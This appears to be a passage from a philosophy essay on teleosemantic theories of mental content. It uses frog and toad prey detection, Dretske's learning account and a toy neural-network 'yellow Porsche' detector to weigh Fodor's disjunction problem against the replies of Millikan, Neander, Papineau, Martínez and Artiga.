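Teleosemantic theories of content explain what a signal means by the function of the signal or of the mechanism behind it. Since the 1980s, the stock example has been a frog that snaps at passing flies. By then, biologists already knew a good deal about how frogs and toads recognise prey.

### Frogs, toads and small moving things

A frog hunts by sight, but only for things that move. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) remark in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that it will starve to death surrounded by motionless food, and that it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. They suspected that some of this selectivity arises in the eye itself. Most researchers assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light falling on it, and had tested frogs' eyes mainly with small spots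 of light. Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while showing frogs a much wider range of objects, including things a frog would eat.

Each frog lay still on a cork platform, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. The experimenters attached objects to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them with a large magnet outside. They found four groups of fibres, which responded respectively to lasting contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. A fibre in the convexity group fired when a small dark object, no more than about 3° across, moved into its patch of the visual field. An 8° square entering a 7° patch produced no response if it entered edge first, but a good one if it entered corner first. A pattern of dots moving as a whole had little effect, but if one dot moved separately, the fibre responded to it as though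 the others were not there.

In another test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, seven inches from the frog's eye. The fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

These recordings show what makes a nerve fibre fire, but that may not be what makes a frog snap. From the early 1960s, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the behaviour directly, using toads. According to doc.surf's *vision in toads*, a toad sat in a small glass cylinder while a strip of cardboard circled around it, and Ewert recorded how often the toad turned towards the strip. Common toads preferred a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, to the same strip turned at right angles to its direction of movement.

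Cells whose responses match these preferences are in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. According to *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, worm-like objects activate these cells most strongly, and the cells fire before the toad turns and snaps. After damage to a nearby region, the pretectum, both the cells and the toad lose their selectivity.

Healthy toads also go after things they cannot eat. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, mention leaves moving in the wind and suggest that habituation may stop a toad from approaching them repeatedly. Turning towards a leaf or a strip of cardboard is an error if the toad's signal means "worm", but not if it means "small thing moving lengthwise".

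### Fodor's argument from natural selection

Philosophers usually simplify the frog example by imagining that a single signal makes the frog snap, and that in its ancestral pond nearly all the small dark moving things within reach were flies and nearly all the flies were good to eat. "Fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" then applied to nearly the same things among those that ancestral frogs met, just as F and G applied to the same vehicles among the ten used in training.

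Most teleosemantic theories take a trait's function to be whatever past effect explains why natural selection favoured it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, this allows for malfunction, because an organ can have a function it can no longer perform. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. Functions can therefore differ from dispositions, and a signal can be wrong even about things that regularly set it off, which a purely dispositional theory could not allow.

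Fodor, who once devised a teleosemantic theory and then became one of the approach's most persistent critics, questioned whether biological function can settle what the frog's signal represents. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, and the small dark moving things around them were flies, then snapping at small dark moving things helped them just as much. The history of selection therefore seems to fit "fly detector" and "detector of small dark moving things" equally well. If the signal's content depends on which description we choose, then our choice determines the content, rather than any fact about the frog.

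Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, gives the point a mathematical form. For any candidate content C, a signal can be a hit (it fires and C is there) or a false alarm (it fires and C is not there), while a silence can be a miss or a correct rejection. The detector's contribution to fitness is

P(hit)·w(hit) + P(miss)·w(miss) + P(false alarm)·w(false alarm) + P(correct rejection)·w(correct rejection)

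where P is the probability of each outcome and w is its average value to the animal. Choosing a different C changes the labels on the outcomes, but the total stays the same.

Suppose that 100 small dark moving things passed an ancestral frog, that 80 were flies and 20 were specks of dirt, and that the frog snapped at all of them. Each fly added 5 units of fitness, each speck subtracted 1, and not snapping at other times did not reduce its fitness. Let A be the set of everything that ancestral frogs actually met. The last row of the table gives the frog's version of G.

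| If the signal means | Hits | Value of hits | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 80 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 380 |
| Small dark moving thing | 100 | 380 | 0 | 0 | 380 |
| Fly, or anything not in A | 80 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 380 |

This result holds even if the categories don't cover exactly the same things. Twenty specks of dirt fall under "small dark moving thing" but not "fly", yet the total benefit is the same for both categories, so we can't determine what the signal means from the size of the benefit.

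### Selection of green balls, selection for small ones

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that helps to answer Fodor. A closed tube holds balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. Discs with holes divide the tube into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the lowest level. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones. A small ball would have got through even if it had been painted red, but a large green one would not.

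Hearts have always made a thumping noise as they pump. But only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so there was selection only for pumping. Defenders of teleosemantics reply to Fodor that functions depend on what there was selection for, and that this depends on causes, not on which things a category includes.

This reply succeeds when coextensive categories differ in their causal roles. For example, a parasite might feed on its hosts' kidneys. All its hosts also have hearts, but natural selection preserved the parasite's ability to find them because they have kidneys. The parasite would still have been fed if its hosts had kidneys but no hearts.

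Nothing similar can separate "triangular" from "trilateral", which apply to the same figures in every possible situation. Fodor objected that we can think of a figure as triangular without thinking of it as trilateral, so thoughts must differ in ways that selection cannot explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that if the two have all the same causal powers, they may be one property that we represent in two ways, perhaps through a concept of angles or a concept of sides. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) defend a similar position against Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who had used Fodor's argument to deny that biological functions give rise to content at all. Mann and Pain argue that a theory of content based on biological function has to explain how a signal can be true or false, but not how it can present the same thing under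 different descriptions. That seems reasonable for a detector, whose errors would be the same under either description.

The frog raises a harder problem because the fly's being small, dark and moving played a causal role, unlike the colour of Sober's balls. It made the frog's eye respond, and being food made the snap worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, and so it is healthier and has more offspring. There was selection for each of these effects. Sober's distinction rules out properties that merely accompany a causal chain, but it does not single out one link in the chain.

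In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates two choices that a theory must make about what the frog's signal represents. Horizontal indeterminacy is uncertainty about whether the signal represents the fly or another event leading to the signal, such as the pattern of light on the frog's retina. Vertical indeterminacy is uncertainty about which of the fly's properties the signal represents, since the fly was at once an insect, a small dark thing and a meal.

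### Frog food or a small dark thing?

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the mechanism that uses the signal, which in the frog is the system that aims and shoots out the tongue. This system's function is to feed the frog, and the signal's content is whatever had to be true for the system's response to work on the occasions when it succeeded. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal means "frog food", and snapping at a pellet is an error.

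The signal does not have to be reliable. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving was useful when there was danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, draws a comparison with sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though almost all of them die without doing so.

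Millikan can also rule out the pattern on the retina, because the pattern does not feed the frog. The frog would never have caught anything without the pattern, but Artiga points out that we are supposed to take the signal as given and ask what else its user needed. Once the signal has fired, whether the frog gets fed depends only on what is in front of it.

The problem is that the signal's user needed many conditions to hold. A frog gained nothing from a poisoned fly, or from a good one if a crow was nearby. Does the signal then mean "unpoisoned food with no crow about"? Millikan answers, using the example of a male hoverfly that chases females, that the mechanism producing the signal must have some way of tracking what the signal means. The male's eyes cannot distinguish fertile females from infertile ones, so the signal means "female" and not "fertile female".

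Martínez replies that a signal can carry information about fertility without distinguishing fertile females from females in general. Suppose that nine females in ten are fertile, and that the signal raises the probability that a female is present from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Then it also raises the probability that a fertile female is present, from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent. The same calculation works for a fertile female that will live long enough to reproduce. Martínez finds no stricter kind of information in Millikan's account that would exclude these conditions.

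Paul Pietroski (1992) objected to theories like Millikan's with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu cannot see colours until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that goes into a state, B, in response to red. Its descendants enjoy the sensation and climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley below at that time, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, B means something like "fewer snorf this way", because climbing helped the kimu when it led them away from snorf. Pietroski thinks that B means "red". Living kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would willingly walk up to it.

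Millikan accepts that B is about snorf and denies that a signal can mean only what the senses respond to. If that were so, a tortoise could not think there was food ahead, because it cannot see that something is nutritious. Papineau suggests that Pietroski's verdict depends on adding detail to the story. If the kimu also used their sight of red to find apples and avoid blood, the condition that served all these purposes would be redness, and B would mean "red". If B only moves them out of danger, "snorf-free" is a natural enough interpretation. This is a good reply for a creature with a simple escape reflex, but Pietroski's kimu are already more complicated than that, because they enjoy seeing red and seek it out.

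Karen Neander agrees with Pietroski about the kimu. On her theory, a signal's meaning depends on what the sensory mechanism was selected to respond to. Redness caused the kimu's mechanism to produce B, but the absence of snorf never did, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Similarly, a frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrients, so the frog's signal means something like "small dark moving thing" rather than "food". The theory needs no further rule to exclude poison and crows from the signal's meaning.

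The pattern on the retina remains a problem, because the eye certainly responds to it. Neander adds a condition for such cases. Selection favoured responding to the pattern as a means of responding to the thing that produced it, not the other way round, so the content is that thing.

Ewert's experiments fit this approach well, since they explain a toad's behaviour by the size, shape and direction of movement of what it sees. Neander argues that the sciences of vision need contents of this sort. But on this theory a healthy animal has few ways to be wrong. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right, and so is a toad that turns towards a cardboard worm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of misrepresentation on Neander's theory is a frog with a damaged thalamus, which will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Visual illusions could also produce errors in undamaged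 animals. Still, if a similar theory applied to the yellow Porsche detector, its signal would probably mean a certain colour and outline. Firing at a taxi that shared them would then be correct, which brings the signal's meaning uncomfortably close to the response category.

Martínez adds that it is unclear how such modest contents could lead to the contents of human beliefs. We can believe that something is a fly while knowing that a speck of dirt might look the same.

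### Papineau on whose fault it is

Papineau decides between these two by asking what each part of an animal is specifically for. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen around the body, which keeps the animal alive. If the lungs fail and no oxygen reaches the muscles, the heart has still done its job. Its specific function is therefore to pump, though it also shares further functions with other organs. Papineau takes this idea from a 1995 paper by Neander.

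A frog's prey-catching system catches an insect, the frog swallows and digests it, and nutrients enter the blood. If the stomach fails to digest a fly, the system that caught it has not malfunctioned. Papineau concludes that the system's specific function is to catch flying insects, and that its signal means "flying insect in such-and-such a direction".

One objection is that the signal also belongs to a larger system for filling the stomach, and to a still larger one for nourishing the frog. Papineau argued in a 2003 paper that such considerations make the content indeterminate. The later reply is that we can explain the larger system by saying only that one part catches prey and another swallows it. We need to mention the signal only when we explain how the catching part works, so the signal belongs specifically to that part.

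In 1995, Neander used the same idea to conclude that the frog's detector represents "small dark thing". Papineau attributes the disagreement to Neander's assumption that nothing in a healthy animal can malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful, which implies that a healthy frog does not misrepresent a passing speck of mud. Papineau rejects this assumption, arguing that catching mud cannot be the system's function because the frog gains nothing from it.

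But the frog also gains nothing by catching a fly without nutrients. The appeal to specific functions separates catching from swallowing and digesting, which happen one after another. It seems less able to separate "flying insect" from "food", since both describe what the tongue hits at the same moment. One could say that the catching system hasn't malfunctioned when it catches a fly without nutrients, but Neander could say the same when it catches mud. Papineau would need some further reason to count only the mud as an error.

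### Using the whole cluster

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to pick one property from the list and discard the rest. A detector can evolve only if something makes properties that the animal can detect keep occurring together with properties that are useful to it. Martínez's example is an imaginary creature that eats anything orange and round. Most of the orange round things near its ancestors were peaches. Peaches are nutritious, and because peach trees produce more peach trees, the colour, the shape and the nutrients have stayed together for generations.

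To find the signal's content, we start with the detectable and useful properties that explain why the detector evolved, and find the mechanism that kept them together. We then add every other property that this mechanism keeps together with them, such as having certain DNA. The result is one of Boyd's property clusters, in this case the one we call a peach, so the signal means "peach". If the Earth were one self-regulating system, it would also count as a mechanism that keeps these properties together, and the cluster would include the planet's iron core. To avoid this, Martínez chooses the most specialised mechanism, the one whose cluster is contained in the clusters of all the others. For a frog whose ancestors ate only flies, the same procedure should give "fly".

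Artiga finds two difficulties with Martínez's theory. First, patterns of light on the retina also occurred regularly with flies and helped to explain why the detector evolved. Martínez does not give the signal's user the role that Millikan does, so nothing seems to exclude these patterns from the cluster. Second, some signals apparently mean a single property, such as "red", which may not belong to any cluster of the right kind. A defender of the theory must either claim that every content is a cluster or have a different theory for the exceptions.

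Artiga's own theory starts with Millikan's question of what the user needed, which rules out the retinal patterns but leaves several properties of the prey. The theory then selects the property that best explains why the others occur together. Suppose that a dragonfly eats only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, through the way mosquitoes develop, but being small does not explain why it is winged or nutritious, so the signal means "mosquito". Honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and their success depended on the water being liquid and evaporating. Being H₂O explains both properties, so the bees' signal means "water". When the user needed only one property, such as redness, the second step is unnecessary.

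Artiga argues that the most explanatory property is the content because we attribute content partly to explain behaviour. If we say that toads represent flies, we can understand in one step why they respond to moving shadows, strike at small objects and digest what they catch. This makes the property useful for describing the animal, but perhaps doesn't prove that the signal means it. The theory also assumes that some explanations are objectively better than others.

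Real dragonflies eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects as well as mosquitoes. The presence of aphids does not explain the presence of mosquitoes, so Artiga accepts that the signal means "aphid or mosquito or leafhopper" and so on, or roughly "bug". This disjunction is less damaging than "fly or pellet" because every kind of insect on the list fed the dragonfly's ancestors and no pellet did, and snapping at a pellet is still an error.

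The table applies the theories to a simplified frog whose ancestors ate only flies. In this example, a poisoned fly still counts as a fly and looks like any other.

| Theory | The frog's signal means | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a poisoned fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | error |
| Neander | small dark moving thing | correct | correct |
| Papineau | flying insect | error | correct |
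| Martínez | fly | error | correct |
| Artiga | fly | error | correct |

No experiment on the frog would decide between the rows, because all five theories are compatible with everything the frog does. Their defenders have to appeal to how well the contents explain behaviour and how natural they seem. The last three verdicts seem closest to how people ordinarily describe frogs. But Artiga concedes that people disagree about the right answer for such simple animals, and a frog's signal may have no single content. Papineau used to think so, and Daniel Dennett regarded the indeterminacy as harmless.

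### Swampman and functions without history

All five theories make content depend on the past. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact duplicate of him out of the materials there. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did, and friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from past selection, Swampman's brain states have no functions, and on a teleosemantic theory they mean nothing. Many people find this absurd. By the same reasoning, the brain states of a frog that formed by chance this morning would mean nothing, even if it were already catching flies.

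Some defenders accept the conclusion and try to make it less strange. Fred Dretske imagined a freak storm in a junkyard producing a duplicate of an old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. He thought we would be wrong to call the gauge broken, as we might want to, because nobody designed it to measure anything. If we can change our minds about the gauge, perhaps we can also change them about Swampman.

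Papineau has another reply, which does not revise the ordinary concept of representation. Chemists who say that water is H₂O do not have to worry about an imaginary water made of XYZ. Teleosemantics, on this view, is likewise a claim about what representation consists of in the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. Papineau admits that teleosemantics would be false if a Swampman really existed. This reply may not be enough for a theory of what content is. The critic wants to know why history should matter to a signal that guides behaviour equally well without it, and pointing out that such signals are rare does not answer that question.

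Other philosophers have tried to define function without appealing to history. Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing has a function if some system regulates it towards a goal, as the body regulates its temperature. On his view, a brain state represents prey if a mechanism tends to correct the state whenever it fails to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is whatever it could do that would contribute to the animal's fitness. Swampman could have functions of either kind from the moment he came into existence.

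Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that Schroeder's and Nanay's theories both rely on dispositions, and that this causes trouble however their defenders specify the relevant circumstances. Suppose those circumstances include the animal's actual body and surroundings. A blindfold prevents the visual system from correcting anything, so on Schroeder's theory a blindfolded person's visual images would lose their content. On Nanay's theory, if an animal could not improve its fitness whatever it did, because it was badly injured or the last of its species, the states that guide its movements would represent nothing, though the animal plainly still acts.

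The alternative is to count only what would happen under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because standard conditions for dissolving do not include cling film. But the standard conditions for a visual system include healthy eyes, intact nerves, enough light and no blindfold. Hundertmark argues that these are all conditions in which everything is working as designed, and design in living things is a matter of past selection, so the account depends on history again.

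This resembles the difficulty of defining ideal conditions for the yellow Porsche detector without assuming what its signal means. Hundertmark's second step is weaker than the first, because someone might find a definition of standard conditions that mentions neither content nor history. Hundertmark also grants that theories such as Gualtiero Piccinini's, which base functions on what traits of a type do, can avoid the dilemma. But these theories need a criterion for when two traits belong to the same type, and a Swampman's organs are an awkward case for that too.

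### Does the frog's signal mean G?

The frog's version of G is "fly, or anything not in A", where A contains everything that ancestral frogs met. It matches "fly" in every encounter that contributed to the frog's evolution, so it gets the same 380 units. Measuring functions by their past extensions therefore cannot rule it out.

An account based on causes can select flies over G. If an ancestral frog had snapped at a lead pellet that no frog actually met, the pellet would not have fed it, even though the pellet is in G because it is not in A. A fly that no frog actually met would have fed it. So the frogs' success depended on catching flies, not on catching members of G, just as a ball's progress through Sober's toy depends on its size. G also fails if we ask, as Neander does, what made the eye respond. A boulder that no frog ever met is in G too, but it would not have activated the convexity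 detectors.

This argument relies on what would have happened in cases that never occurred, and a sceptic could ask why we should prefer ordinary causes to gerrymandered ones. Artiga discusses a related complaint of Fodor's, that teleosemantics cannot exclude contents like "mosquito or pellet", or equally "mosquito or flying pig", if there were no pellets or flying pigs during the dragonfly's evolution. Following Kim Sterelny, Artiga replies that separating natural properties from grue-like ones is a problem for all of philosophy, so it would be unfair to demand a solution from theories of content in particular. This is a fair defence against Fodor, but it means that a functional account still needs something like the distinction between natural and contrived categories to say which properties are causes.

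A causal account can still allow a T cell's response to mean "foreign", even though that category ranks low in naturalness, because attacking foreign things helped ancestral animals survive.

Rejecting G still leaves the content of the frog's signal undetermined. Each link in the causal chain has its own contrived counterpart, such as "small dark moving thing, or anything not in A" and "food, or anything not in A". The test about cases that never occurred rules out these counterparts but leaves the ordinary categories they were built from. To select "fly", the account also needs a principle for choosing among the links, and Millikan, Neander and Papineau each propose a different one.

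Unlike the frog, the yellow Porsche detector also has no ancestors. No earlier detectors survived because they fired at yellow Porsches, and it leaves no descendants. If its signal has a function of its own, not just one derived from the trainer's intentions, some other process must have kept certain of its connections because of what they did. Many teleosemantic theories allow learning to be that process, and Dretske made it central.

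## Dretske's learning period: choosing by what was learned

Dretske first tied content to learning in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On this account, a signal comes to carry a certain piece of information while a person or animal is learning, and that information remains its content even when something else later triggers it. The content therefore depends on the learning period, not on everything that ever makes the detector fire.

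### Information during learning

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, uses a strict definition of information. A signal r carries the information that a thing s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given that the gauge is working, its reading makes this certain. Like the natural meaning of smoke, information in this sense cannot be false. Information also requires a lawful connection. If all the spheres in a room merely happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic.

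To teach a child what a bird is, someone shows the child birds and other things and corrects the mistakes. If this works, the child develops an inner state that responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, so the child has made an error.

The detector's learning period is its training on the ten vehicles. By the end of that training, if the detector fires at one of the ten, that vehicle is certain to be a yellow Porsche. From then on, the signal means "yellow Porsche", so firing at the yellow taxi is an error.

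But a firing also makes it certain that the vehicle belongs to G, because every yellow Porsche does. Dretske accepts that information nests this way. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square. As Fodor (1984) explains in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Dretske gets a single content by taking the most specific information the signal carries. F is more specific than G, so the signal means F, whether or not G is contrived. However, "yellow Porsche in T" is more specific than either, and if the signal meant that, the detector would be wrong to fire at any new yellow Porsche. Dretske could answer that the connection with T is not lawful, since the detector would have fired just as readily at a fifth yellow Porsche. This is a good answer, but it appeals to what the detector would have done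 with vehicles outside the training, which include the taxi.

### The taxi before the whistle

Fodor doubts that there is a principled line between learning and use. Nobody can say exactly when a child stops learning "bird" and starts using it. This objection is weaker against a manufactured detector, because an engineer can often say when a network's weights stopped changing. Still, it is unclear why that moment should matter to what the signal means. Fodor adds that the account covers only learned signals, so it doesn't explain how innate ones could be false.

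Fodor calls these points "mere limbering up". His main objection concerns things the learner did not meet during training. Suppose someone learns to signal Fs without a single mistake, and after training ends a non-F sets off the signal. Dretske counts this as an error. But nothing in the learner changed when training ended, so the same non-F would have set off the signal a minute earlier. Information depends on lawful connections, which also cover cases that never occur. The training had therefore already connected the signal with "F or that non-F", and the later firing is correct. In the same way, the detector would have fired at the taxi if it had gone past just before training ended. Its signal therefore never carried the information that a vehicle was a yellow Porsche, only that it was a yellow Porsche or a yellow taxi.

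According to Fodor, Dretske counts possible causes in this way elsewhere. On a planet with both H₂O and XYZ, someone might learn the concept of water only from XYZ. Dretske holds that this person's beliefs about water are about "H₂O or XYZ", because H₂O would have produced the same response.

Dretske's own summary contains a related tension. Everything that a child learns to call water contains oxygen, so one could ask why the child's inner state means water and not oxygen. Dretske replies that we can test the child with rust or air. If the child does not respond, then the properties that carried information about oxygen did not cause the child's responses to water. A similar test rules out G, since the detector does not respond to a new red Porsche. But if calling rust "water" would have shown that the child had learned a different concept, it is hard to see why calling an aeroplane "bird"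 shows only a mistake.

Fodor considers a reply on Dretske's behalf, that if the taxi had appeared during training, the trainer would have corrected the detector for firing at it, but not for firing at a yellow Porsche. Fodor rejects this reply because it makes content depend on the teacher's corrections instead of on the connection between the signal and the world, on which Dretske based his theory. It also explains the learner's content by the teacher's intentions, which already have content, and the theory was meant to explain content without presupposing any. This second reason has less force for a manufactured detector, whose labeller's intentions may well matter.

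Even if the trainer's corrections count, they don't rule out every version of G. So far, T has been a fixed set of ten vehicles, but one could define a rival as "yellow Porsche, or not among the training cases, whichever those turn out to be". If the trainer had shown the detector the taxi, the taxi would have been a training case, so it would not have belonged to this rival, and the correction would have been right for both categories. No correction the trainer made or might have made can separate F from this rival, because every correction concerns a vehicle shown in training and the two categories differ only over vehicles that the trainer does not show.

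### Recruiting an indicator

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske shifted attention to why an inner state comes to control behaviour. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) explains the account with a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door. A rise in temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door and not to the furnace. It may be connected that way because the friend found that opening the door cools the house. Dretske calls a cause that explains the connection a structuring cause.

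Learning can also supply structuring causes. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on. A state C in its brain already occurs when the light is on, but at first has no effect on its paws. After enough rewards, C causes the rat to press the lever. Dretske says that C indicates the light, meaning that the two go together as strictly as information requires. He also says that C came to control the movement because it indicated the light. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, and this function fixes its content. If C later occurs in the dark, it has failed to perform this function, and the rat has made an error.

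C also indicates many other things, but Dretske holds that only one of these connections explains why C causes the movement. Lockery and Stich test this claim on one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat, while viceroys, in this example, look the same but taste fine. A bird eats several foul monarchs, a monarch that contains none of the substance, and a viceroy or two, and learns to avoid anything that looks like them. Its state C could mean "foul monarch", "monarch" or "monarch or viceroy". Only the foul monarchs punished the bird, so Dretske's rule seems to select the narrowest content. But if a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a lever during a flash of light, the same reasoning implies that its C means only the flashes that led to food. Lockery and Stich find this implausible, since the rat cannot tell those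 flashes from the rest. If the bird's C instead means everything the bird cannot tell from a foul monarch, the bird is never wrong.

Dretske could reply that C gained control because every flash, rewarded or not, raised the chance of getting food. That gives the rat's state a sensible content. But by the same reasoning, everything that looked like a monarch raised the chance of a foul taste, so the bird's state would cover viceroys too.

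Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring causes are facts about which conditions occurred together, not facts about what an inner state indicates. If they are right, "because it indicated F" is even less likely to separate F from G, since every member of F that the detector fired at during training was also a member of G.

### One training run under two names

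Unlike Dretske's rat, a neural network doesn't start with a state that indicates yellow Porsches. Its initial weights are arbitrary, it makes mistakes, and training gradually produces whatever state comes to set off the signal. But for a network, we can write down exactly what the training depends on.

Let x₁ to x₁₀ be the images of the ten vehicles and y₁ to y₁₀ their labels, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let w be the list of the network's weights and f(x; w) its output for image x. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels:

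L(w) = (1/10) × the sum over i of ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single vehicle. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeats the update

new w = w − η∇L(w)

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased.

Suppose one trainer labels the ten vehicles according to F and another labels them according to G. F and G agree on every vehicle in T, so the two lists of labels are the same. The two losses are therefore the same function of w and have the same gradient everywhere. If both networks start with the same weights, they have the same weights after the first update and after every later one. The argument still holds if the images are used in random order, as long as both runs use the same order. It also extends to learning by trial and error, provided that rewards depend only on what the learner does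 in the cases it meets.

Training on yellow Porsches is therefore the same process as training on members of G. In an account of content, we can still use the final weights to reject G, as in a dispositional theory, where G is ruled out because the detector does not respond to new red Porsches. But we cannot say that the weights are as they are because the training was on F rather than G, if this means that training on G would have produced different weights.

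One of F and G may explain the process better than the other, even though it is a single process. Shaking Sober's toy is also a single process, but the balls reached the bottom because they were small, not because they were green.

### The half of G that no training case had

A simpler detector makes it easier to see what F might explain and G might not. In place of a camera, it has three inputs. The first is 1 if the vehicle is yellow, the second is 1 if it is shaped like a car, and the third is 1 if it is missing from a stored list of the vehicles in T. Otherwise each input is 0. The detector multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and fires if the total is above zero. With a standard choice of loss, each training vehicle pushes each weight by an amount proportional to

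(y − p) × input

where y is the label and p is the probability that the detector currently gives to "yes". The constant changes as if its input were always 1.

Suppose all the weights and the constant start at 0, so that p is 0.5 for every vehicle. The first update, averaged over the ten vehicles with a step size of 1, raises the weight for yellow to 0.1 and the weight for car shape to 0.05, and lowers the constant to −0.1. The third weight stays at 0. Further updates might bring the first two weights to 20 and the constant to −30. The detector then fires only at yellow cars, so it gets all ten training vehicles right and responds to the six new ones just as the original detector did.

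The third weight never changes, because the third input is 0 for every training vehicle. This suggests the best reply to the argument from identical updates. Being yellow helps explain how the detector developed, because it changed the inputs and through them the weights. The half of G made up of things outside T explains none of that development, because the training included no such things.

If the third weight had started at 50, training would have left it at 50. The detector would have got all ten training vehicles right and then fired at everything new, as a G detector should. But that behaviour would have come from its starting weights rather than from learning.

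A sceptic may try to use the same reasoning to favour G. H contains everything that is a yellow Porsche or in T, and a yellow Porsche is anything that belongs to both G and H. All ten training vehicles belonged to H, including the six marked "no", so it seems that only belonging to G made a difference. We can't answer this by counting the parts of each category, because whether F or G is the compound one depends on the language.

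A better answer starts from what would have changed the camera's input. If someone had painted the red Porsche yellow, it would have joined both F and G, and its image would have changed. If the trainer had left it red and dropped it from the ten, it would have joined G but reflected the same light. So the image depends on the car's colour and not on whether the car belongs to G. This is a good reason to say that G did not shape the detector, although, as with the frog, it assumes that colours are causes and that contrived properties are not.

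The same test does not favour yellow Porsches over images of them. Suppose all four photographs of yellow Porsches shared a visual pattern that the other six lacked. Every update would have been the same if the trainer had replaced the cars with cardboard models that produced identical photographs, but the updates would have been different if the trainer had kept the cars and put a blue filter over the lens. The cars affect the loss only through the images and labels. They do explain why the photographs had the pattern, so we can say that the detector developed as it did because of the cars or because of the pattern.

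Dretske had already faced this problem in a 1986 paper about ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which normally takes them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone can use a bar magnet to lure them up to their deaths. The magnets then seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen-poor sediment is, but there has been no error if they indicate only the direction of the local magnetic field.

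Dretske proposed that a creature's signal can mean a distant thing, rather than something nearer such as the magnetic field, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the distant thing. No fixed list of nearer causes would then cover all the ways of detecting it. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is always complete eventually. For the yellow Porsche detector, the list is complete as soon as the trainer stops adjusting it, and the signal could mean "an image of one of these kinds". In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring learning for content in general, but still required it for content that explains behaviour. This leaves open how an unlearned signal could mean the distant thing.

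### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem does not depend on how a signal was learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions under which a signal means X:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the signal.
2. If anything else causes the signal, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not merely a matter of history.

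Foxes cause the "dog" state only because they look like dogs and dogs cause it. If dogs didn't cause the state, foxes wouldn't either, but someone could learn to recognise foxes and still respond to dogs. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's. A dog salivates at a bell because it once salivated at food, but its salivating does not mean "food".

G fails the first condition. It is not a law that members of G set off the yellow Porsche detector, since almost nothing outside T sets it off. We can reach this verdict without calling G contrived or consulting the training record.

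However, F has trouble with the second condition, as Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II* using shrews that people mistake for mice. Shrews cause the "mouse" state because they look like mice. If they stopped causing it, that might be because they no longer looked like mice or because looking like a mouse no longer caused the state. In the second case, mice would not cause it either, so the dependence would run both ways. Fodor's defenders can say that the first change is smaller, since it requires only learning to tell the two animals apart, but Cummins does not find this persuasive.

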